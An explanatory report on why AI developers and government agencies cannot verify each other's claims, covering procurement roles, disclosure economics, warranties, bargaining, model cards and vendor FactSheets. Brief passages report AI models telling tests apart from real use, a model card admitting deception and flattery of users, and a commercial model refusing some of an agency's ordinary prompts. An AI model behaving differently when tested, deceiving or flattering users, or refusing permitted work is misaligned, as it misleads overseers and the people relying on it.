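# Why AI developers and government buyers cannot verify each other's claims

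## What is it that each side cannot see?

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess veterans' benefit claims, match faces at airports and pick out possible military targets in imagery, and they buy most of it from private companies. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. The buying agency has to rely on what the developer, the company that trained the AI model inside the system, says about the system's safety and ability, while the developer has to rely on what the agency says about how it will use the system. Often neither can check the other's claims, a situation that can be called mutual opacity.

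*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the forms in which vendors describe their AI products to public bodies, lists the obstacles on the buyer's side: corporate secrecy, scarce technical expertise, the agencies' absence from the design work and the complexity of modern systems. Officials at all five departments and agencies that GAO examined said they had limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. The developer's side of the problem emerged in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) publicly disagreed over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models.

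### From the developer to the caseworker

Suppose a benefits agency wants a tool that summarises claim files for its caseworkers. The agency may never deal with the firm that trained the model. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the US government, published a draft clause for such purchases, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft names four roles, which the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer designs and trains the model. An operator hosts and runs it on cloud computers. An integrator adapts it to the job by writing the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question), connecting it to document sources and limiting what it may do. A service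 provider delivers the finished application. One firm can fill several of these roles, and for most purposes "integrator" can refer to everyone between the developer and the agency.

The model is the trained network alone. The system is the model plus its instructions, tools, data, safeguards and users. A statement that is true of the model can therefore be false of the system. If the integrator connects the caseworkers' tool to last year's policy manual, the tool will give wrong answers even though the model has not changed.

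The developer knows what went into training the model and how it did in the company's own tests, but has never seen a claim file. The integrator knows the prompt and the document sources, but usually understands no better than the agency why the model responds to them as it does. The agency knows the files, the law, the backlog, the skill of its caseworkers, and what happens to a claimant when a summary leaves out a diagnosis.

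Information does not pass easily along this chain. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that an AI provider may have no contract with the government and may not even know that it is supporting a federal contract. BSA, a software industry group, objects that contractors have no way to "flow up" the government's requirements to developers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the draft's "eyes off" provisions, under which technical controls would keep contractors' staff from viewing government data at all. This would protect the claimant's privacy, but it would also remove one way for a developer to learn how its model fails.

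Sometimes the agency did not ask for the AI. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA's requirements did not call for. GSA therefore had nothing specific to test it against.

### Protections and checks

Developers guard against harm through training, safeguards and usage policies. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes all three for Anthropic's model Claude. Training adjusts the model itself to follow human intentions more reliably, and these changes stay with the model wherever it is deployed. Safeguards are separate mechanisms around the model. Some only monitor use, for instance by scoring requests for risk, while others block it. The usage policy is a contract term in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes.

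An agency can test the effects of training from outside by giving the model awkward requests and checking its responses. The safeguards it gets depend on the version it buys, and the wrong version can cause problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the issue. A usage policy is harder to verify, and in this case the developer is the side that cannot see whether it is followed. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means inside the Pentagon and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

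One way to check a claim is to run an evaluation, a planned test of what a model or system does on chosen tasks. The benefits agency might score the tool's summaries of a thousand old claim files against those of an experienced caseworker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Audits vary greatly in depth. An evaluation could show that the tool got 980 summaries right, but it would take something like an audit to show that the developer had run its own published test five times and reported the best run.

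### Four claims and the evidence for them

Each side asks the other to believe that it is competent and safe to deal with. In the benefits agency example, that makes four claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the model is safe | Full results of attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of it, bad results included; tests of the safeguards; records of incidents | Mostly the developer |
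| Developer: the model is able | Error rates on the agency's own work | Nobody until the two sides combine the model with the agency's files and correct answers |
| Agency: its use will be lawful | Records of prompts, outputs and the decisions that followed; the legal advice behind them | The agency, some of it under classification |
| Agency: its staff can use the system well | How often staff catch the system's mistakes under a normal workload | The agency, if it has measured this |

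The claims that outsiders most often see in print are developers' safety claims, which appear in summaries of test results. Brundage and colleagues find that public information about these tests rarely includes the exact conditions or shows whether the conclusions apply in other settings. So even with a long list of good results, the agency has to guess what the developer tried and how hard it tried.

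The competence claim looks easier to check because the agency can try the tool, but the agency has to build its own tests. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist, because the services vary too much. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a system that judged structural damage from aerial images. Its officials identified two problems that a general accuracy figure from the vendor would not have shown: the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to have trouble with images from regions outside its training data.

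In this kind of testing, the agency is the one keeping secrets. In its guidance, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to test on data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the real work as closely as possible. Letson and colleagues report that GSA's draft would also let the government run automated benchmarks without disclosing them. This secrecy is reasonable because a vendor who knows the test can train for it, but a developer whose model fails may be unable to judge whether the test was fair.

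Access to an agency's records would only partly help a developer verify that the agency's use was lawful. If the developer could read every prompt, it could see what the agency did, but the two might still disagree about whether the law allowed it. The agency's lawyers may also have given their advice in a classified memorandum.

Evidence of an agency's own competence with AI may never have existed. GAO found that four large departments and agencies did not systematically record lessons from their AI purchases. FEMA's officials told the vendor what they had noticed about dwellings but did not document it, and FEMA then extended its use of that vendor for another 12 months. It has since retired the system. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, after deciding it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify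 its cost. Officials there also recorded no lessons, although the department had other AI purchases under way for the same purpose. If a developer had asked either agency how well its staff worked with AI, the agency would have answered honestly but with very little evidence.

### Secrets, and things nobody knows

Some facts stay hidden because the side that knows them benefits from hiding them. A developer that wants a contract has reason to publish its good results and soften or withhold the bad ones, and an agency that wants a powerful model has reason to describe its plans in mild terms. This part of the problem would disappear if each side told the other everything it knew.

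Other facts must stay confidential even when both parties are honest. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are the developer's main asset, and GSA's draft expressly exempts contractors from disclosing them, along with source code and trade secrets. A full description of a safeguard would help people get around it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons, for much the same reason. Agencies must protect classified plans and other people's medical records. An outsider whom both sides trust can sometimes inspect this material and report only a conclusion.

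*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that public bodies buy from vendors, describes vendors citing trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny of their algorithms, training data and decision logic. A buyer who is refused this information cannot tell whether the vendor is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a bad result.

There are also facts that nobody has. A programmer writing ordinary benefits software types in a rule that refuses a claim if income exceeds the limit. Anyone with the code can tell what will happen to an applicant who is one dollar over. Developers build a neural network without typing in such rules. They start with an enormous set of adjustable numbers, run examples through the network, and adjust the numbers after each batch to bring the output closer to what they want. They end up with numbers that determine how the model will respond to any given input,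 apart from some deliberate randomness, but in general the only dependable way to find out the response is to run the model on that input.

Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what happens inside a model, but the work is slow. A model processes words as long lists of numbers, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that these are difficult to understand even with recent tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues had reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

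Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic. It proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier pessimism rested on a misreading of the evidence. If this is right, finding the cause of a fault should become much easier. But knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to predict how the whole model will handle a claim file unlike any in its training data.

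This is why candour is not enough. Even if the developer showed the benefits agency everything in its laboratory, including the model's weights and failed tests, neither would know how the tool will treat the first file that combines two rare illnesses with a badly translated letter. Similarly, the agency cannot predict what an emergency or a change of government will lead it to ask of the tool in two years' time.

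A model's success at one task is also not a safe guide to its performance on others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the abilities of leading systems "jagged". In early 2026 those systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. With a person, success at the harder task would be fair evidence about the easier one. More testing does help, a few cases at a time, but the report also found that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can make good behaviour in a test a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. Not knowing also sometimes suits a developer, who can avoid awkward findings by never running the tests that would produce them.

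### How different is buying a truck?

An agency that buys trucks specifies the payload, range and braking distance, and rejects any truck that falls short. Because physics is regular, the test results also hold for many conditions that weren't tested. A truck that stops in time from 60 miles an hour with a full load will stop in time from 40 with half a load. Test results for ordinary software generalize less well, but a buyer with access to the code can compare it with the written requirement, and a programmer can fix the faulty line. The district court noted that Claude models are not updated this way. Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which then needs fresh testing.

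GAO similarly distinguishes AI from a delivered product, reasoning that AI needs ongoing assessment. It found that agencies often prefer to buy AI as a continuing service. A deployed Claude model is static, so GAO overgeneralizes when it bases its argument partly on AI systems continuing to learn from new data. But a system built on a static model still needs ongoing assessment, because the claim files change and the integrator edits the prompt, and last year's acceptance test soon no longer describes the system in use.

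The contrast between buying AI and buying a truck has limits. Brundage and colleagues observe that cars, aircraft and food often face stricter independent scrutiny than AI does, but that in many cases this scrutiny began only after major disasters. A truck is therefore easy to specify partly because of past experience, much of it painful. Large conventional programs also contain faults that no acceptance test finds, and modern trucks run on software too. Supplier secrecy is also an old problem. GAO had earlier found that the Pentagon reported lower readiness and higher maintenance costs when it failed to obtain the data rights it needed for weapon systems.

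Some of the trouble with AI purchases comes from poor buying practices that would cause the same trouble with any product, such as trucks. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven, the system that picks out possible targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements, because it wanted the capability as fast as possible. The officials then found that they could not hold the vendors to their weekly deliverables.

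## Why does private knowledge make trust hard to establish?

Sellers of horses, houses and trucks usually know more than their buyers, and economists have worked out when that gap ruins a market and when it does little damage. Their results apply only partly to AI purchases, because each depends on assumptions about who knows what, and in several of the best-known models only one side has private information.

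### Used cars and health insurance

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars as an example. In its model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows x. Buyers know just the average quality of the cars on sale.

Suppose the price is 1. Owners of cars better than 1 keep them, so the cars on sale have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average quality falls to 0.375, which is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on sale are worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys one. Economists call this adverse selection, where the terms on offer lead sellers to withdraw the better goods and leave the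 worse ones on the market.

Ignorance alone would not have this effect. If owners knew as little as buyers, an average car would be worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between.

Unlike someone who sells a car, a developer who licenses a model to an agency still has the model, so good models do not leave the market in quite the way good cars do. Private knowledge is more likely to reduce what developers spend on quality. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by an average, the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A developer that does an extra year of safety work that no agency can check will get the price of an average model, so it has less reason to do that work next time.

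Adverse selection also occurs when the buyer has the private knowledge. Akerlof's example is medical insurance for people over 65, who know more about their own health than the insurer does. When the insurer raises the premium, the healthiest people drop out, the remaining applicants are sicker on average, and there may be no premium at which the insurer can break even. In a 1956 American survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. A developer that will share the blame for harm is in a similar position. If agencies most want help with the riskiest uses, charging everyone more will drive away the low-risk customers first.

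### Why silence should count as bad news

Akerlof's owners of good cars cannot prove that their cars are good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers who can prove what they are selling. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the law forbids false labels but allows vague ones or none. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A box with no label is presumably empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague and may as well print the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist whom the buyer will never meet again. Lecture notes from MIT describe this full disclosure principle and Akerlof's lemons principle as "roughly inverses".

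By this reasoning, an agency should assume the worst about any result a developer leaves out, and developers who expect this should publish everything. Vendors actually disclose much less, and the theory's assumptions help explain why.

One assumption is that someone can check the claim afterwards. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim, while "The model refused 980 of these 1,000 requests" is closer to the diamond's weight, provided the agency can run the same requests on the same version. Grossman finds that the lemons problem returns if sellers can neither make checkable statements nor offer warranties.

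The buyer must also be able to notice when information is missing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. A sceptical buyer again forces full disclosure, but only because the buyer in the model can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An agency doesn't know how many tests the developer ran, so it can't tell how many are missing.

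Milgrom suggests modelling this kind of uncertainty but does not pursue it. Suppose scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, half of all developers have never run the test, and an agency can't tell those developers from the ones hiding a score. Untested models would score 50 on average, so silence no longer implies a score of zero. In equilibrium, every developer that scored below about 41 stays silent, and the agency treats all silent developers as if they had scored about 41. Developers with poor results could not hide this way if the agency knew that every developer had run the test. An agency may therefore learn more by requiring one named test than by asking developers to be open.

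Buyers also have limited attention. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. An official with time to read only ten of 200 test results would see the developer's best ten, and could infer that the other 190 were no better than the worst of those. The official would not be fooled, but would still know very little about the AI model's failures.

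Grossman warns that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and notes that some buyers don't know what to ask. A house, for example, can have too many possible defects to list in advance. A law requiring sellers to disclose everything important might help, but sellers who fear lawsuits may bury the buyer in irrelevant detail.

Disclosure can harm the party that makes it, which matters especially for the agency. When an agency refuses to describe a classified operation, the developer can't infer that the operation is unlawful, because an agency with a lawful plan would also refuse. Developers have a similar excuse for withholding details of their safeguards.

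### Warranties when either side can cause the failure

A seller who can't prove a product is good can still promise to pay if it fails. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. A good lawyer gives up little by offering these terms, while a bad one gives up a lot. In Grossman's model, buyers therefore take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality.

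The proof assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure. An agency using AI can, because it decides which tasks to give the system and how carefully staff check the output. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, analysed products whose performance depends on the actions of both buyer and seller. Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. When neither side can see the other's choices, both face that temptation.

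*Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties* (Tan, 1988) uses a closely related model. Suppose a working product is worth 100 to the buyer, and the seller will refund 60 if it fails. A failure then costs the seller 60 and the buyer 40. Each would have to bear the full loss of 100 to take as much care as is best for the two of them together, but their losses add up to only 100. A larger refund gives the seller more reason to build a good product and the buyer less reason to look after it. Tan remarks that full coverage might even lead some buyers to break the product deliberately.

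*Double Moral Hazard*, by Coricelli and Luini, summarises Cooper and Ross's finding that warranties cover only part of the loss. Cooper and Ross also found that both sides provide too little if quality and care are complements, meaning that each does more good when there is more of the other. If one can substitute for the other, the result is ambiguous. AI purchases probably involve both cases. A good model is of little use in a job it does not suit, but a careful caseworker can make up for a mediocre model by catching its mistakes.

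A developer's refusal to guarantee its model fully is weak evidence that the model is bad. In *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard*, Lutz (1988) used an economic model much like Grossman's but added how carefully the buyer uses the product, which the seller cannot observe. According to Coricelli and Luini, Lutz showed that in this setting a limited warranty with a low price can signal high quality. Tan cites several studies of real products in which the link between warranty coverage and quality was weak and not always positive.

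Economists have found some ways around the problem. Coricelli and Luini describe work by Kambhu in which the buyer pays a different amount from what the seller receives and a third party takes the difference, so the two sides' losses no longer have to add up to 100. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, studied coverage that falls over time. The seller sets the quality only at the start, while the buyer has to take care for as long as the product lasts. Generous early coverage followed by none can therefore give both sides good incentives, and under certain conditions the outcome is as good as if nothing were hidden. Such a warranty would be harder to arrange for AI, because an integrator may keep changing the system long after the sale.

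A warranty may work even if only one side's work can be observed. *Quality Implications of Warranties in a Supply Chain* considers a product that combines a supplier's components with a buyer's, much as an agency's system might contain a developer's model. If the buyer's quality is observable, a warranty based on failures in use leads to the best possible quality, even though the supplier's quality stays hidden. An agency that kept good records of its own use, and let the developer or a trusted outsider see them, could more easily hold the developer responsible for failures. Without such records, the developer can blame the agency's documents for a bad summary and the agency can blame the model. In Palfrey and Romer's model of such disputes, in *Warranties, performance, and the resolution of buyer-seller disputes*, the likelihood of a dispute depends partly on how well each side can observe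 true quality.

### Haggling over terms

Even if both sides agreed about the facts, private knowledge could prevent a deal that would benefit both. Suppose an agency wants a developer to lift a restriction on how it may use a model. Only the agency knows what this would be worth to it, and only the developer knows what it would cost. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) asked whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee a deal whenever the worth exceeds the cost.

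"Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Each side gains by misstating its value, and rewarding both for honesty would take more money than the trades produce. The result assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that the two ranges overlap. It also assumes that both sides care only about their average gain, that either can refuse to take part, and that no outsider contributes money.

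A simple bargaining procedure, first studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson, shows how deals fail. The developer and the agency each name a price at the same time. If the agency's offer is at least as high as the developer's demand, they settle on the midpoint. Suppose the developer's cost and the agency's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, a developer whose true cost is 50 demands about 58, and an agency that values the change at 60 offers about 48. The deal falls through, even though it would have created 10 units of value.

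Under this procedure, deals happen only when the gap between worth and cost is at least 25, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure achieves a higher average gain. For every worthwhile deal to happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least 16.7 per negotiation on average, which equals the entire gain from those deals. With this procedure and no outside money, the two sides miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals but lose only about 16% of the possible gain, because the deals that fail are the ones with little to gain.

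A profit-seeking broker makes things worse. If the two sides can trade only through the broker, it earns most by allowing only deals where the gap is at least 50, which are just a quarter of the worthwhile ones. An integrator that controls an agency's only route to a model has some of the same power, although unlike the broker it also does useful work on the product.

The theorem has limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with only two possible values on each side, in which a fixed price produces every worthwhile deal. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is also sometimes possible without their assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to each party however much it already has. The most important limit for AI purchases is that the theorem assumes each side knows what the deal is worth to it. An agency often doesn't, because the value of a model depends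 on facts that only the developer knows. The theorem helps explain why negotiations over terms break down, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust a safety claim.

### Two secrets in one decision

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a deployment is worth 100 if it succeeds and −200 if it fails. The chance of success is p times q, where p is the soundness of the model and q is how well the planned use fits what the developer tested. Only the developer knows p, and only the agency knows q. Each is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.6.

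If both are high, the chance of success is about 90% and the deployment is worth 70.75 on average. If one is high and the other low, it is worth −29, and if both are low, it is worth −92. The average over many possible deals depends on who is willing to withdraw.

| Who withdraws when its own factor is low | Deals that go ahead | Average value per possible deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Only those with both factors high | 17.7 |
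| One side only | Those in which that side's factor is high | 10.4 |
| Neither side | All | −19.8 |
| Distrust stops every deal | None | 0 |

Suppose the two sides share all gains and losses equally. A developer with an unsound model knows that the deal will lose at least 29 and that half the loss will be its own, so it withdraws. It does not need to know q, nor does the agency need to know p. An agency with an unsuitable use withdraws for the same reason. The average is 17.7, the same as an all-knowing referee would achieve, although neither side has revealed its secret.

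Rewards for going ahead change this. If the developer's sales staff gain more than 14.5 from closing a deal, their gain outweighs the company's share of the loss, and they will offer an unsound model even to a careful agency. The average then falls to 10.4. The agency may not notice anything wrong, since a deal still looks profitable on average when its own use is suitable. If officials also have an adoption target, and meeting it is worth more than 30.25 to them, they will go ahead with unsuitable uses as well, and the average falls to −19.8. Officials need the larger reward because half of the agency's unsuitable uses would now involve an unsound model.

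So hidden knowledge does little harm when both sides bear the losses, but a great deal when sales or adoption targets reward them for going ahead. These incentives also affect the value of an audit. Suppose a perfect audit checks the model, and a bad result stops the deal. If the developer already withdrew its unsound models, the audit would find nothing wrong and add nothing. If the agency was chasing a target in that case, the average would stay at 10.4. The audit would add 7.25 per possible deal if only the agency was withdrawing, and 30.25 if neither side was.

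Distrust can also bring back Akerlof's result. If a developer never withdraws and the agency believes that fewer than about 29% of the developer's models are sound, the agency will refuse every deal, even for its most suitable uses. The sound models will then go unused too.

This example makes the problem look a little easier than it is, because either weakness alone is enough to make a deal a mistake. If a failure cost 125 instead of 200, a deal with one weakness would be slightly worthwhile and only a deal with two would be a mistake. Neither side could tell on its own that a deal had both. Without talking, the best they could do would be for one side to withdraw when its factor was low. That would give an average of 20.3, compared with 21.1 if they shared what they knew. The loss from not sharing is still small, and two sides that shared every gain and loss would have no reason to lie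 to each other.

### Shared ignorance, reputation and politics

The example assumes that the developer knows p and the agency knows q. Often neither does, since nobody can predict how a model will handle cases unlike any in its tests. A developer that can't tell sound models from unsound ones can't withdraw the unsound ones, and the average is only 10.4 even with a careful agency. The average is the same when a developer ignores what it knows, though here nobody has behaved badly. Making the developer pay for failures wouldn't help it choose which models to withdraw until it learned more about them, for instance through further testing.

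The example also covers only a single deal. Grossman left out repeat business to give sellers the strongest reason to hide things, but developers usually hope to sell to the same agency again. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, describes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect profitable sales later. Akerlof argues that brand names let customers retaliate by buying less in future.

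Reputation can discipline an agency too, if developers are free to turn down its next contract. But it works only if people discover failures and remember them. The four departments and agencies that did not systematically record lessons from their AI purchases lost much of the information on which a vendor's reputation should depend. Reputation also works slowly against rare failures, which may not appear until well after the agency has renewed the contract.

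Finally, the example treats the agency as a single party that bears its own losses. When a benefits tool leaves out a diagnosis, much of the loss falls on the claimant, who had no say in the deal. The official who met the adoption target may have moved to another job by the time anyone finds the error. Political leaders also sometimes order an agency to start or stop using a product for reasons unrelated to p or q.

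## What can an agency learn from a developer's own documents?

A developer's existing documents are the evidence about an AI system that takes the least effort to produce. For years agencies bought software that scored or flagged people without getting even those. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs. They wanted to know what policy judgments the programs contained and how useful and fair they were, but almost none of the replies contained this information. Overbroad claims of trade secrecy were one obstacle. As *Disclosure or Marketing?* points out, the agencies also often lacked basic facts themselves, such as what data the vendor had used for training.

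Many federal agencies were in a similar position in 2024. They listed 1,757 AI systems in that year's inventories and judged 227 likely to affect people's civil rights or physical safety. According to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*, agencies reported that no documentation existed on the data behind at least 25 of those 227 systems, and they had no access to the source code for at least 105. The Veterans Health Administration was acquiring a program to predict chronic disease but could not say how the company had obtained the medical data used to train it.

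### Cards and fact sheets

A model card, normally written by the developer, summarizes a model's purpose, training and test scores, and the risks the developer found. A system card covers the model together with the safeguards and tools around it, and a data card describes a dataset. For a fact sheet, the buyer writes the questions and the vendor, who may be only an integrator, answers them. In each case, the developer or vendor decides how much to disclose.

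An agency may learn very little, because the developer can choose to say very little. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) gives examples. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, business partners, users and human trainers, which would fit almost any large model. xAI released Grok 4 without a card. In the one it published later, xAI acknowledged deception, flattery of users and political bias, but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about them. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias", so a buyer who reads both cannot tell whether xAI fixed the problem or stopped reporting it. These are probably not the best cards in the industry, and Hickok's organisation had already opposed federal use of Grok.

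A model card is most believable where it reports a weakness, since the developer gains little by inventing one. It can also show an agency what to test. If the developer tested only in English, for example, an agency with many Spanish-speaking claimants knows to test Spanish first.

### What M-26-04 makes agencies ask for

Federal agencies must now ask for such documents when they buy a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text in response to a prompt. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out the rules. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

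Agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- model, system or data cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the memorandum's principles

Of these documents, only the cards are likely to contain test results, and Vought's memorandum sets no minimum for them. It describes what cards "often" include and notes that few vendors produce all three kinds. Hickok objects that a vendor can comply by giving generic answers, and that two vendors' answers may differ so much in detail that an agency cannot compare their risks.

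An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the system prompt, the content filters, the results of the vendor's bias tests and the methods behind them, and any changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model. The testing methods are therefore optional, although a score means little without them.

Extra requests are also supposed to stay close to the memorandum's purpose, which is to enforce two principles from a 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The principles are that models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. A benefits agency worried about missing diagnoses can fairly call that a question of truthfulness. An agency that wants to know whether an intruder could use the model to get into its network would do better to rely on other rules, such as OMB's general guidance on buying AI.

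Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. Most agencies lose little by this, since their staff could not work out a model's behaviour from its weights anyway. Existing contracts are a bigger gap because agencies need to amend them only "to the extent practicable", which Hickok calls a massive loophole. However, OMB wants the changes made before an agency exercises any option to extend a contract.

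Departments have since turned the memorandum into purchasing instructions. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers to include the required elements in their planning and solicitations. The Pentagon followed in October with three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials use the first to choose which transparency requirements suit a purchase, and the other two supply matching language for the solicitation and the contract. Each part of the Pentagon may tailor the wording to the risk, so two offices could ask the same vendor for different evidence.

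### Where the card stops

Even an excellent model card describes only the model, but a caseworker uses a larger system built around it. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a commentary for public buyers, lists what that system may add: a reseller's moderation controls, an integrator's search and ranking components, and the agency's own documents, prompts and access rules.

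Suppose the card for the benefits agency's model correctly reports that the model rarely leaves facts out of medical summaries. The integrator's software splits each long claim file into passages and gives the model only the ten that best match the caseworker's question. A diagnosis in the eleventh-ranked passage never reaches the model, so the summary omits it. A reseller's filter might also block text about self-harm, so that the summary of a veteran's file omits a suicide attempt.

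TAIRC recommends a dated record of the exact configuration, tied to the developer's general documents, and an agreed list of changes that would make earlier tests invalid. Otherwise, as the system changes, the documentation can become "misleading without containing a single false statement". The final version of GSA's AI clause addresses part of this problem. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must tell the government within seven days of a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. This requirement helps only if the contractor notices that a change has had one of these effects.

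### Thirty-nine FactSheets

The most detailed evidence of how vendors answer government questions comes from cities, counties and states. In 2023 a group of them formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of the responses. Its reviewers mainly check whether a sheet is complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

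For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the firm TechBetter analysed 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, on which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means substantive disclosure.

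Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 earned a 3. On training data, 22 earned a 1 and ten earned a 2. One vendor in the lowest group wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" and gave no other details. No sheet earned a 3 on performance, and 21 reported no results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number.

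The numbers that vendors did report are hard to use. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If that meant 18 right answers out of 20, the true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. With 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to between 88% and 92%. A buyer who does not know what the vendor tested cannot tell which range applies or whether the questions resembled the agency's work. Some vendors reported business benefits instead of accuracy, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time".

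Another vendor admitted that its chatbot scored 79.5% against a target of 90%. It earned only a 2 because it did not explain its method, but a company inventing a figure would probably have chosen a better one. By Grossman's reasoning about apples, a buyer should rate every silent competitor below this vendor. In practice, a vendor loses very little by staying silent when more than half of the others do the same, and an official skimming the registry may well prefer a competitor's sheet that promises "high accuracy".

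These vendors had all chosen to deal with a coalition that asks for disclosure, so vendors in general may be less forthcoming. The scores also involve some judgment, because the scale was not designed for this questionnaire and the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which score.

### Why vendors say little

Part of the explanation is that vendors use the registry to advertise. They told the researchers that they wanted exposure and a chance to stand out from competitors. An agency may first learn of a product from its FactSheet, so few companies would list their failures there.

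Vendors also assume that competitors will read whatever they write. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning anyone can obtain it under public-records law. Such laws commonly protect trade secrets, but a firm with ten employees and no lawyer may not want to depend on that. Another vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors most closely guarded details such as their prompts and how they had adapted other companies' models.

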